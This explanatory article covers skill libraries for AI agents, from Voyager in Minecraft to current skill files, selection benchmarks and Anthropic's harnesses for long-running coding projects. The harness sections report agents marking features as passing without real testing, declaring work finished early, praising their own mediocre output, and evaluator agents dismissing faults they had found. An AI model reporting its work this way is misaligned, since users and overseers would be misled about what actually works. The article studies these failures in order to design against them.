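The "automatic curriculum" proposed tasks by prompting GPT-4 with the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible, the player's situation, and the tasks completed or failed so far. GPT-4 had to reply with one new task that was not too hard, in a short form such as "Mine 3 iron ore". At first the prompt left out details such as health, hunger and the time of day, and it included all of them only after the agent had completed 15 tasks.

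To write the program, GPT-4 also received ready-made functions for basic actions, such as mining a block or crafting an item, and the five most relevant skills from the library. Voyager found these skills by similarity search. The query combined general advice on the task from GPT-3.5 with the latest feedback from the game. In a test on 309 samples, the right skill was among the top five 96.5 percent of the time.

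After a failed attempt, Voyager's next prompt contained the old program, the game's messages, any error from the JavaScript interpreter and a critique from the checker. The checker was a separate GPT-4 call that compared the task with the player's state after the program had run. Voyager added a program to the library only if the checker judged the task complete. After four failures, Voyager moved on to another task, though the curriculum could propose the same task later.

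### From a furnace to smelted iron

One of the skills printed in the paper, smeltFiveRawIron, calls an earlier one, craftFurnace. The early attempts described here are illustrative, based on the paper's prompts and typical error messages, but the final function is real.

Suppose the curriculum proposes crafting a furnace, which takes eight cobblestones, and the player has six. GPT-4's first program only calls the crafting function, and the game returns a message that two cobblestones are missing. The checker finds no furnace in the inventory, marks the attempt as failed and suggests mining more stone. GPT-4 then adds lines that count the cobblestones and mine the missing ones. The inventory now contains a furnace, so the checker accepts the program. GPT-3.5 describes what the function does, and Voyager stores the function.

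Some tasks later, the player is carrying raw iron and the curriculum proposes smelting five pieces. The search returns craftFurnace among the five closest skills, and GPT-4 writes a function that works like this:

```
smeltFiveRawIron:
    if there is no furnace in the inventory: craftFurnace
    find a free space next to the player
    place the furnace there
    smelt 5 raw iron, using coal as fuel
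```

GPT-4 doesn't have to work out again how to make a furnace, and any later skill that needs iron can call the new function.

However, a function that passed the check in one situation could still fail in another. Another printed skill, craftWoodenPlanks, looks for a log in the inventory and mines one if there is none. But it doesn't look in the inventory again to identify the log it mined, so it tries to craft planks of an undefined type. The function works if the player already has a log but fails if the player doesn't, which is the case the mining code was supposed to handle.

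The checker could also pass a program that had done nothing, because it was given only the final state. In one example in its prompt, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the player has killed a zombie, but the flesh could be left over from an earlier fight.

### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues ran each agent three times, for up to 160 prompting iterations. Each iteration is one round of writing and running a program, so it can cover several minutes of play. They compared Voyager with three general methods for language-model agents: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions; Reflexion, which adds written reflections on failures; and AutoGPT, which splits a goal into subgoals. None was designed for *Minecraft*, so the researchers had to adapt them.

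Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times the average for AutoGPT, the best of the other three agents. AutoGPT found 11, 22 and 25 items in its three runs, and ReAct never found more than four. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents and made its first tool of each material up to 15.3 times faster. The table gives the average number of iterations needed to make these tools.

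| First tool | AutoGPT | Voyager without its library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 92 | 7 | 6 |
| Stone | 94 | 9 | 11 |
| Iron | 135 | 29 | 21 |
| Diamond | Never | Never | 102, in one run of three |

The figure of 15.3 is for the wooden tool, the easiest milestone, and the library contributed almost nothing to it. Without the library, Voyager needed only one more iteration to make the wooden tool and reached the stone tool slightly faster. The library helped with iron and diamond tools, which depend on more earlier steps, although a single diamond success in three runs is weak evidence.

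The researchers also removed or replaced other components. When they had Voyager attempt tasks in random order, it found 93 percent fewer items, because many tasks came up before it could do them. Voyager also did worse when it followed a hand-written list of steps towards a diamond than when GPT-4 chose its tasks. Without the library, it kept finding new items for a while and then levelled off. With GPT-3.5 writing the code, it found less than a fifth as many items as with GPT-4.

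Removing the checker from Voyager cut the number of items it found by 73 percent. Without the checker, Voyager could not detect when a program had worked, so it used four iterations on every task and could attempt only 40 tasks in 160 iterations. Some of the drop may therefore come from wasted iterations rather than from bad skills.

### The transfer test

To test whether Voyager's skill library would still work in a different world, Wang and colleagues emptied the player's inventory, generated a new world and set four tasks that Voyager had not done before. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with a limit of 50 iterations. The table shows the average number of iterations for the successful attempts, with the number of successes in brackets if there were fewer than three.

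| Task | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (2) | 39 (1) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 | 30 (1) |
| Bucket of lava | 21 | 27 | Never |
| Compass | 18 | 26 | 30 (2) |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it, so the library mainly saved time, reducing iterations by 22 to 47 percent. AutoGPT failed every attempt on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library, so the stored skills were of some use even to an agent that hadn't written them.

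### What the design depended on

Mineflayer gave Voyager an exact list of nearby blocks and let it perform actions such as walking to a place with single commands, so GPT-4 didn't have to recognize trees or steer around them. The Pokémon agent had to read pixel graphics and spent much of its effort on problems like these.

Voyager's curriculum prompt also ruled out placing, building, planting and trading, because the player's inventory and condition would not show whether such tasks had succeeded. The checker still sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to recognize spider string as evidence of a beaten spider. Many jobs outside games have no equivalent of an inventory to check. For example, an agent that writes to a supplier may wait weeks to find out whether the letter worked.

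GPT-4 had already learned a lot about *Minecraft* in training. *Lomekwi* (2026), a paper on how agents discover tools, gives the example of getting rotten flesh. The agent has to come across a zombie and recognize that zombies drop rotten flesh, which GPT-4 had learned in training but a person new to the game would have to find out. Most of Voyager's discoveries were therefore new to its library but not to GPT-4. GPT-4 was also occasionally wrong about the game. It proposed crafting a copper sword, which the game didn't have at the time, and tried to burn cobblestone as fuel.

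Finally, mistakes did little harm. If the player died, it revived nearby with its inventory intact, and a failed program used up one of 160 iterations. An agent that learns by trying a program up to four times needs a setting where the first three failures do no damage, such as a game or a copy of a codebase, but usually not a live payment system.

### Later *Minecraft* agents

Voyager still had difficulty with diamonds when run with a newer model. In *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026) ran Voyager's published code with GPT-5-mini, a small model from August 2025, and it made a diamond tool in only two of six runs. Their own system, using the same model, made one in all six runs and took about a third as many iterations. With a smaller open-weight model, their system again succeeded in all six runs, while Voyager succeeded in one of six.

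The main difference is that their system keeps repairing skills after storing them. When a task fails, it traces the failure through the skills that took part and proposes changes to each. To protect skills that usually work, it gives each one a value *V*, its success rate minus an allowance for having seen few trials, and applies a change with probability

0.9 × 1/(1 + e^(−5(0.6 − *V*))) + 0.1

A skill with a *V* of 0 has a 96 percent chance of being open to change after a failure, compared with 21 percent for a skill with a *V* of 1. In three runs without this repair process, the system never reached a diamond tool. Shi and colleagues also found that hardly any of Voyager's skills called one another in their runs with the smaller model, although the library was meant to grow that way, as in the furnace example.

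Other developers supplied the skill library themselves instead of having the agent write it. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes Odyssey, whose developers provided 223 skills for *Minecraft*, some carried over from Voyager. Without these skills, a small model with 8 billion parameters largely failed to produce working code for exploring the game.

By the autumn of 2026, agents had gone far beyond diamond tools. The computer scientist Jeff Clune had told Scientific American that an even bigger target for AI was killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, report that four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon did this in 27 hours and 14 minutes. (Two hobby projects had also killed the dragon, one with 37 ready-made *Minecraft* tools and the other in a known world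 on the game's most peaceful setting.)

The Gemini agents had no curriculum and no skill library to start with, but their instructions told them to build reusable tools, test these on short tasks and record lessons in a shared memory. They wrote 2,783 programs and kept 42 helper functions available between them. More than half of the programs referred to a helper that stopped leftover code from a program that had run out of time. Another helper began as one agent's warning, 19 minutes into the run, about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command. The function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs by all four agents. A general-purpose coding agent can thus build a small skill library as part of its ordinary work, without a harness that stores every successful program.

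Faldor and colleagues describe a single run and did not repeat it without the helpers, so it is unclear how much the helpers contributed. The team also had most of Voyager's advantages. It played through Mineflayer, on Easy difficulty, with a model that knew the game well, and it could continue after failures. The players died 605 times, and 22 percent of the programs ended in an error. Dying set them back more than it did Voyager, since a dead player dropped everything it was carrying. Bringing back one essential ingredient, blaze powder, took more than six hours, partly because the player carrying it burned to death.

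### Skill files today

Most current skills are folders of instructions rather than single functions. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. According to Willison (2025), the coding tools Cursor and VS Code were among the early adopters, and OpenAI added skills to its Codex documentation within days.

The Agent Skills *Specification* requires only one file in a skill's folder, SKILL.md. The file begins with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, which should explain what the skill does and when to use it. Instructions follow in ordinary prose. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. An experimental field can list tools that the skill may use without asking for permission.

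The agent loads a skill in stages. It sees the name and description of every installed skill from the start, at about 100 tokens each, so 100 skills would take up about 5 percent of a 200,000-token window. If a description matches the task, the agent opens the full instructions, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. It opens the skill's other files only when it needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a PDF skill whose instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, which Claude reads only if the task involves a form. The skill also includes a script that extracts the form's fields, and Claude can run it without reading the script or the PDF into its context window.

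*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by six parts: the condition that activates it, its instructions, the constraints on where it applies, the tools it uses, its control flow and its intended effects. Most of these were implicit in the code of a Voyager function. A skill file can state them explicitly, but the format doesn't require it.

| | Voyager's functions | Current skill folders |
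|---|---|---|
| Contents | One program | Instructions, often with scripts and reference files |
| Author | The model, during play | Mostly people |
| Selection | The harness inserts the five closest | The model chooses from the descriptions |
| Conditions for use | Checks inside the code, if any | Written out in the description and instructions |
| Test before storage | Must work once in the game | None required |

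Anthropic's *mining* (2026), a skill from a workshop, covers a task that Voyager tried to solve in code, but it contains no program. It gives the depth at which diamonds are most common and states that the usual advice became obsolete when the game changed, and that a stone pickaxe will destroy the diamond without yielding anything. It also recommends one command for digging straight down. The model can adapt these instructions to the situation, whereas a function with the old depth written into it would keep digging in the wrong place. But the model has to interpret the text each time, and it may do so differently. Scripts are better for steps that should run the same way every time, such as extracting the fields of a form.

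The last row of the table matters most for an agent that is supposed to learn on its own. The format's validator checks only the opening fields and the naming rules, not whether the skill works. People wrote most of the skills in use as of March 2026, according to *EvoSkill* (2026). Anthropic said it hoped agents would create and evaluate their own skills in the future.

*SkillsBench* (2026) tested how well agents write their own skills. One session wrote skills for a task, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills to help. Across 87 tasks and three agents, skills written by people raised the success rate by 18 to 25 percentage points compared with using no skills, while skills written by the agents lowered it by 8 to 12 points.

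Agents can write better skills if a system keeps improving them after the first draft. On the same benchmark, *Skill∞* (2026) started from a generic skill and optimized it automatically for each task. The optimized skills had a success rate of 60.7 percent, compared with 56.4 percent for skills written by people, 45.5 percent with no skills and 42.9 percent for the agent's own unoptimized skills. Some robot systems have also revived Voyager's check in a stricter form. In ASPIRE, which *When the World Is the Test Suite* also describes, several coding agents share one library, and a repair enters it only after a separate agent has repeated the success on the original task.

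## What happens as a skill library grows

An agent that stores a skill after every success and never removes one ends up with a large library. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), a library of five skills grew to 41 as the agent worked through one set of questions, and to 235 on a broader set. Public collections have grown much faster. *SkillsBench* counted about 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and two million a few months later.

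Adding skills can improve an agent's performance. *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) gave an agent larger and larger libraries for programs such as Excel and the audio editor Reaper, and performance rose with each increase. Most of the gain came from the first 200 skills, which added between 3.1 points in Reaper and 14.2 in Excel. Going from 400 skills to the full library added at most 0.8 points. Each new skill therefore tends to improve performance less than earlier ones did, but it still adds a description for the model to read and a procedure for somebody to maintain.

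### Adding skills

The usual problem in a growing skill library is near-duplicate skills. If an agent cleaning up a spreadsheet doesn't notice that it already has a skill for this, it will write another one under a slightly different name. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) calls the accumulated result "skill technical debt", after the term for software shortcuts that cause extra work later. A duplicate may work as well as the original, but it makes the right skill harder to pick out.

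Weaker models seem to write more skills, and worse ones. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-4o wrote 384 skills with an average quality score of 5.68, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 with an average of 7.94. Another model scored the skills and gave zero to any whose format would have stopped an agent from loading it.

*SkillsBench* tests whether skills improve agents' performance. Human-written skills raised the average success rate on its 87 tasks from 33.9 to 50.5 percent across 18 combinations of model and harness. An earlier version of the benchmark, described in *SoK* (2026), showed almost the same gain, from 24.3 to 40.6 percent. The table gives the full results for the three agents that also tried skills they had written themselves.

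| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The *SkillsBench* team looked for reasons in a small sample of the records. In ten of twelve runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never looked at the skills, so their content can't have affected the result. In one Claude Code run, the writing used up the time meant for the task. Other skills contained confident mistakes. One told the agent that a 3D scan was in millimetres and supplied a script that converted the units, and the agent submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. (The team later changed that task's test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so this example is weaker than it looks.)

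The setup also limited what the agents could put in their skills. Their instructions barred them from solving the task, so they wrote down what the model already knew and what they could see in the files. Voyager, by contrast, stored code that had just worked. People can add knowledge that the model lacks, which may be why human-written skills raised success by 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics and operations research.

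*SkillGenBench* (2026) notes that the agents wrote these skills for a task they had already seen and used them immediately. The test is therefore weak evidence of how useful a self-written skill would be over months of similar work.

Testing a skill before admitting it, as Voyager did, should catch some of the confident mistakes. In the survey by Badhe and colleagues, some systems run tests on a new skill, some use a model to evaluate it, and some admit it unchecked. The method used to write skills also matters. *Skill∞* tested two automatic methods besides its own optimized skills, SkillCreator and SkillEvolver, which beat using no skills by 2.5 and 9.0 points. None of this keeps out duplicates, because a copy passes any test that the original passes.

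### Describing skills

A skill description such as "process data" fits so many tasks that it doesn't help the model decide when to open the skill. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Xiaoxiao Li, 2026) recommends naming the specific operation, such as computing a rolling seven-day average.

A skill's description can do harm even if the agent never opens the skill. *The Regression Tax* (2026) compared agents with and without skills in nearly 6,000 runs on office tasks. With skills, agents failed some tasks that they had solved without them. In some of these failures, the presence of a description was enough to change how the agent worked. In others, the agent followed the skill's procedure instead of examining its input properly, or skipped checks it would otherwise have made. The best skills differed from the others mainly in causing fewer of these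 failures.

### Selection accuracy at different sizes

Li tested selection separately from the rest of an agent's work. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received a request and a list of between 5 and 200 artificial skills, and had to name the right one. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent up to 20 skills, declined steadily beyond 30 and was about 20 percent at 200. Li fitted this curve to the results:

accuracy = *α* / (1 + (*N*/*κ*)^*γ*)

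Here *N* is the number of skills, *α* is the accuracy with a small library, *κ* is the size at which accuracy falls to half of *α*, and *γ* sets how steep the decline is. For the two models, *κ* was 84 and 92, and *γ* was 1.56 and 1.72. With *α* at 0.97, *κ* at 92 and *γ* at 1.72, the curve gives an accuracy of 90 percent at 20 skills, 72 percent at 50, 45 percent at 100 and 20 percent at 200. Li calls the pattern a phase transition, but the decline in these figures is more gradual than abrupt.

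Similarity between skills mattered more than their number. With 20 clearly different skills, the models made no mistakes. When Li instead paired each of ten skills with a similar one, such as computing a sum and computing an average, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points.

Li's models had to name a skill, but a working agent can also carry on without opening one, and this is the more common failure. For *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) took tasks from *SkillsBench*, always installed the human-written skills for each task, and added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills from a public marketplace. The table gives averages for three open-weight models from early 2026: GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

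| Irrelevant skills | Relevant skills opened | Runs that opened no skill | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5% | 9.2% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 67.8% | 13.0% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.6% | 50.8% | 38.6% |

(The middle columns cover 86 tasks and the last column 82.)

Without skills, the same models solved about 29 percent of the tasks, so the benefit of having skills fell from 22 percentage points to 9 as the library grew. Success rates may not show the problem at first, because a capable model can often solve a task without the relevant skill. On a smaller set of tasks, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills cut the share of relevant skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened from 81.3 to 30.9 percent, but its success rate fell only from 64.9 to 62.2 percent.

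*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents missed the right skill much more often than they chose a wrong one. It tested Claude Code with 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills installed. Performance dropped between 1 and 10 skills, especially for weaker models, and then changed little. The few wrong choices mostly involved broad, overlapping skills such as "test-driven-development" and "software-architecture".

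The models can still recognize most of the right skills in a long list. When Liu and colleagues asked them to choose from the library of more than 1,000 skills without doing the task, they picked out 73.9 percent of the relevant ones. Telling the agent to plan its use of skills before starting work helped less.

Length alone doesn't explain the failure either. On ten of the tasks, the researchers replaced the irrelevant descriptions with meaningless placeholders of about the same length, and the share of relevant skills the agents opened rose from 18 to 63 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that each readable description may act as a small instruction to watch for a certain situation, and that the agent has to keep track of all of them while it works. They base this interpretation on how the agents behaved, not on measurements inside the models.

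### Ten skills for one sales report

A made-up example shows how overlapping skills can crowd out the right one. Suppose a shop's agent has to report last week's sales per product after refunds, and its library contains one suitable skill, net-weekly-sales. Each option has a weight for how well it fits the request, and the agent chooses it with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all options. If the right skill has a weight of 20 and opening no skill has a weight of 1, the agent chooses correctly 20/21 of the time, or about 95 percent.

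Over the next few months the agent adds nine similar skills, with names like sales-summary and revenue-by-product. Each has a weight of 2, so the total is now 20 + 9 × 2 + 1 = 39. The chance of choosing the right skill falls to 20/39, or 51 percent, even though the agent picks each new skill only about 5 percent of the time. If it picks sales-summary, it gets a table with no error message. The totals are wrong because that skill doesn't subtract refunds, and the agent may never notice.

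Merging the nine extra skills into two would bring the chance back to 20/25, or 80 percent. Clearer descriptions that cut each wrong skill's weight to 0.5 would raise it to 78 percent.

Putting all ten into a "sales" folder doesn't by itself change the agent's chance of picking the right skill. The agent picks the folder 38/39 of the time and then the right skill 20/38 of the time, so the chance is still 51 percent. The folder helps if the shorter list lets the agent compare the skills more carefully, such as by reading their full instructions. If that cut the weight of each wrong skill in the folder to 0.2, the chance would rise to 89 percent.

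### Narrowing the choice

Choosing from shorter lists improved accuracy in Li's experiments. With large libraries made up of groups of three near-synonymous skills, choosing a group first and then a skill within it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45 percent to between 83 and 85 percent, and GPT-4o's from about 63 to 72 percent.

Liu and colleagues also tried having a separate model call choose up to five skills before the agent started, and the agent saw only those. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, this raised the success rate from 38.6 to 51.6 percent, the same as with no irrelevant skills. A list of 10,000 skills was too long for one call, so the harness first retrieved candidates by similarity and a model chose among them. This gave a success rate of 50.4 percent, compared with 41.5 percent for similarity search alone.

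The extra call also saved money because the agent no longer had to keep the full list of skills in its context. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, a run used about 547,000 tokens instead of almost two million. The median selection time was 19 seconds, or 41 seconds with the retrieval step. The method's main weakness is that the selection is final. Tasks had 2.5 relevant skills on average, but the agent saw only 1.8 of them, so it could lack a skill it needed halfway through a task.

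### Combining skills

An agent is more likely to miss at least one skill when a task needs several. If the choices in the sales example were independent, an agent that needed three such skills would choose all three correctly 13 percent of the time with the crowded library and 86 percent with the original one. In Liu and colleagues' tests with 1,000 irrelevant skills, agents opened 38.0 percent of the relevant skills on tasks that needed one skill and 14.8 percent on tasks that needed four or more.

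Skills that help individually may not help as much together. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) warns that the effect of a library is not the sum of its skills' separate effects. In *SkillsBench*, tasks with two or three human-written skills gained 19.0 points and tasks with four or more gained 10.1, but these were different tasks and may have differed in other ways.

Opening the right skill doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Han and colleagues scored agents from 0 to 1 on how completely they carried out a skill's steps and avoided what it prohibited. In runs that scored below about 0.5, agents did worse than on the same task with no skills. An agent that abandons a procedure halfway may have committed to a tool or file format that it then fails to use properly. The best combination of model and harness averaged only 0.613, counting missed skills as zero.

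Long procedures are especially hard to follow because the agent has to work out its current place from a growing transcript. In *SKILL.state*, Badhe, Tiwari and Chung (2026) replaced the transcript with a short structured record of the current state. At each step, the model receives the skill, this record and the latest observation, and updates the record. Over 200 steps in a simulated warehouse, 94 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's actions were correct with the record, compared with 74 percent with the full transcript. The record also cut token use from 2.6 million to about 122,000.

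The gains were smaller on customer-service tasks. The success rate was 58.3 percent for a retailer, compared with 51.7 percent for the best alternative, and 32.4 percent for an airline, compared with 28.1 percent. Someone also has to decide in advance what the record should contain for each kind of task, and any detail it has no place for is lost by the next step.

### Revising and deleting skills

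A skill can pass every test and then stop working because something it depends on has changed. If the shop's sales software renames a column from "amount" to "net_amount", every skill that reads the old column breaks. An agent may fix the code for the task in front of it without updating the stored version, so the same error recurs in the next session.

Song and colleagues built SkillOps to repair the skill library. SkillOps uses logs and simple rules to find duplicates, failing skills, missing checks and outputs that don't fit the next skill's input. It then merges, repairs or retires skills and adds checks and converters, with almost no model calls. An agent built around it succeeded on 79.5 percent of household tasks in the text-based benchmark ALFWorld, 8.8 percentage points more than the best alternative.

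That figure is weak evidence about the effect of maintenance, because the agent also had its own planner and its library contained 200 curated skills without the defects that the researchers added to larger libraries. When they gave maintained libraries to other retrieval-based agents, success rose by only 0.68 to 2.90 points. Repair made a much bigger difference in the *Minecraft* system by Shi and colleagues.

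*Selm* (2026) offers some evidence for deleting skills. Its system started with five spreadsheet skills and an accuracy of 17.5 percent, and adding five more did not change accuracy. In the next round, it added two skills and marked down four that had received bad feedback, and accuracy rose to 30.0 percent. After further edits and the removal of three skills, the final library reached 36.43 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for the same model with no skills. Because the system added, edited and removed skills together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from deletion. Such evidence is scarce. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Yubo Li, 2026) reviewed 124 papers and found that benchmarks still report too little about how libraries change over time.

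Better models can also make a skill unnecessary. In *SkillAudit* (2026), skills helped least where agents already did well without them, probably because there was less left to improve. A change of model is therefore a good time to retest old skills.

Deleting skills the agent hasn't used for a while is riskier. In Liu and colleagues' largest library for this test, half of the runs opened no skill although the right ones were installed, so a rule based on use alone would have removed good skills that the agents had overlooked. It would also remove skills that are rarely needed, such as one for a yearly tax return. Repeated failure after the agent opens a skill is a better reason to delete it. If the agent never opens a skill, its description should be improved first.

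## Coding projects that run for days

A skill describes how to do something, but an agent that builds a large program over many sessions also needs to know what earlier sessions finished, what they broke and what is still missing. It can read much of this from the code, as Holloran's agent does, but code doesn't show which features no session has started or why an earlier session left a function half-written.

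### A different prompt for the first session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described a harness for coding projects that run for days in November 2025. The article starts by reporting that Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest coding models, could not build a production-quality web app when it ran in a loop with compaction and was given only a short request, such as to build a clone of the claude.ai chat site.

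In Anthropic's harness, the first session has its own prompt and builds none of the requested features. It creates four things for the sessions that follow:

- init.sh, a script that starts the app on a development server;
- feature_list.json, a list of everything the finished app should do;
- claude-progress.txt, a log of what each session has done;
- a first commit in Git, a version-control program that stores snapshots of a project, called commits, each with a short message.

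For the claude.ai clone, the feature list had more than 200 entries, all marked as failing at first. An entry looks like this, with the wording slightly changed:

```
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "The New Chat button opens an empty conversation",
  "steps": [
    "Open the main page",
    "Click New Chat",
    "Check that the chat area shows the welcome screen",
    "Check that the sidebar lists the conversation"
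  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Later sessions may change only the last field. According to ZhiKe AI's *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*, the prompt strongly forbids deleting or editing the tests, and Anthropic chose JSON, a strict data format, because the model damaged the list less often in JSON than in ordinary formatted text. The format does not prevent the model from making these edits.

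Every later session opens with roughly the same routine:

```
pwd                          (confirm the working folder)
read claude-progress.txt
read feature_list.json
git log --oneline -20        (list the last 20 commits)
run init.sh
in a browser: start a chat, send a message, check the reply
choose the most important feature that still fails
```

The agent builds that one feature, tests it, sets its "passes" field to true, commits the code and updates the log before the next session begins. A packaged version of the harness on PyPI, a public index of Python software, comes with a warning that each session takes 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, 200 features would take about 17 to 50 hours.

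### Intentions, snapshots and tests

The progress file, Git and the tests each supply something the others can't. Suppose the chat clone's progress file contains the line "Search works. Next: highlight the matching words." A new session could find the search function in the code, but it could learn about the planned highlighting, and any reasons for earlier choices, only from the progress file.

The claim that search works may be false, or a later change may have broken it. The agent can check by searching for a word in the running app. If the search fails, the agent can go back through the earlier versions of the code in Git. Because each session commits one feature, it can test search at a commit halfway back and keep halving the range. Among 200 commits, it finds the faulty one in at most eight tests. It can then undo that change and keep the rest.

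Git restores only files, so it can't unsend an email from the app or recover customer data from a database outside the project. If the agent restores the whole project to an earlier commit, the progress file reverts too, and any note about why the later attempt failed is lost unless the agent writes it again.

The "passes" field is a note, so it can become outdated. The opening test covers only a few basic functions, so a session can break an older feature without noticing. If each new feature had a 2 percent chance of silently breaking an earlier one, a project of 200 features would end with about four wrongly marked as passing. Retesting every finished feature in every session would catch these, but it would take 20,100 feature tests instead of 200. Automated tests make this practical, since a script can repeat a check without the model clicking through the app again.

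### Half-built features and early finishes

Anthropic designed the routine to address particular failures. Without it, the agent tended to attempt the whole app at once and run out of context partway through a feature. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened from undocumented, half-working code, and it spent much of its time getting the app to run again. Compaction didn't prevent this, because the summary often lacked clear instructions. Limiting each session to one feature makes the agent more likely to finish that feature. The commit and log entry at the end leave a usable starting point, and the test at the start of the next session shows whether the app works.

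Agents also marked features as done without testing them properly. Claude would check the code or send the server a request from the command line, but not notice that the feature didn't work for someone using the page. Results improved considerably when Anthropic gave Claude Puppeteer, a program that controls a browser, and told it to test as a person would. But Claude could not see the browser's built-in alert boxes, so it still missed some bugs in features that used them.

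Premature completion appeared later in a project, when a new session saw that much of the app worked and declared the job finished. A model that doesn't remember the original plan can easily make this mistake, because a missing feature often leaves no visible gap. A chat site with 60 of its 200 features may look complete. With the feature list, the agent can count the 140 failing entries instead of judging by appearance.

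Other developers don't let the agent decide when to stop. In the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, a script starts a new session with the same prompt whenever one ends. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) describes a Claude Code version that intercepts the agent's attempt to stop and makes it continue until it meets a stated completion condition or reaches a maximum number of rounds. Without a good test of completion, the agent will either stop with work missing or keep changing a finished program.

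Wilson said that when the first session wrote a complete list of hundreds of features in advance, later sessions had to implement that session's design mistakes too.

### Giving the testing to another agent

In the November harness, the agent that wrote a feature still decides whether it works. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, found that agents praised their own work even when a person could easily see it was mediocre. His design for Anthropic therefore split the job among three agents.

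A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The planner avoids technical details, because an early error in them would spread to everything built on it. A builder, which Rajasekaran calls the generator, implements the specification in stretches called sprints. Before each sprint, the builder proposes what it will make and how to test it, and an evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree. After the sprint, the evaluator uses the running app through a browser and grades it against the agreed proposal. If any score falls below a threshold, the work goes back to the builder with a list of faults. The agents communicate through files.

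Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent by asking each to build a tool for making retro video games. Both used Opus 4.5. BestHub's *Anthropic’s Agent Harness* gives the times and costs.

| | Single agent | Planner, builder and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Editors | Usable, with a cramped layout | More complete, with AI-generated sprites and levels |
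| Playing the game | Characters appeared but ignored the controls | The player could move and jump, with some physics errors |

The single agent built something that looked like a game maker but couldn't make a playable game. The larger harness avoided this because its evaluator tried to play the game. One sprint's contract had 27 criteria for the level editor alone, and the evaluator found faults such as a logic error that broke the delete key. The builder's own unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, had missed another bug.

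The comparison covers one run of each kind, and the harness run cost $200, 22 times as much as the single-agent run. Anthropic could have spent the same amount running the single agent 22 times and keeping the best result, or told it to continue for six hours. The evaluator's bug reports are better evidence for the design than the difference between the two apps, because they show specific faults that the builder missed at first and then fixed.

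A separate evaluator agent can still be too lenient. Early versions found real problems, then dismissed them and approved the work. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs for judgments he disagreed with and revised its prompt. Prabaker added that the team had tried showing the evaluator the builder's full reasoning but preferred a short structured handoff. Reading the builder's argument that a feature works may make the evaluator more likely to agree.

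When Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and let the builder work continuously, with the evaluator checking at the end. A run that built a music production program took about four hours and cost $124. In its first report, the evaluator praised the design but noted that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In its second, it reported that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Claude can't hear, so neither report assessed the quality of the music. The people who listened to it thought it was poor.

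For projects that continue after such a run, Prabaker recommended keeping a timestamped log of what the agent tried, which bugs the evaluator found and whether the fixes worked, along with an up-to-date description of the project's structure. Wilson thought the full design mainly suited new projects, because the evaluator would first have to learn an existing product's conventions.

### Three projects with many agents

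These runs lasted hours and had at most one builder. Three projects from 2026 ran for a week or more with many agents working at once.

| | C compiler | Web browser | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | Anthropic | Cursor | Anthropic |
| Duration | Two weeks | About a week | 11 days |
| Agents | 16 | Hundreds, with a peak of about 2,000 | Dozens |
| Code | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | 13 million lines |
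| Human contribution | Tests, harness and part of the design | Instructions and harness | The goal, and occasional comments |

The line counts measure how much code the agents wrote, and more code isn't better. A skilled programmer might have written a shorter browser that worked better.

### The compiler and its tests

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had agents running Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates human-readable code into processor instructions. The agents wrote it in Rust, without internet access. The run took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. Sessions averaged a million input tokens and 70,000 output tokens.

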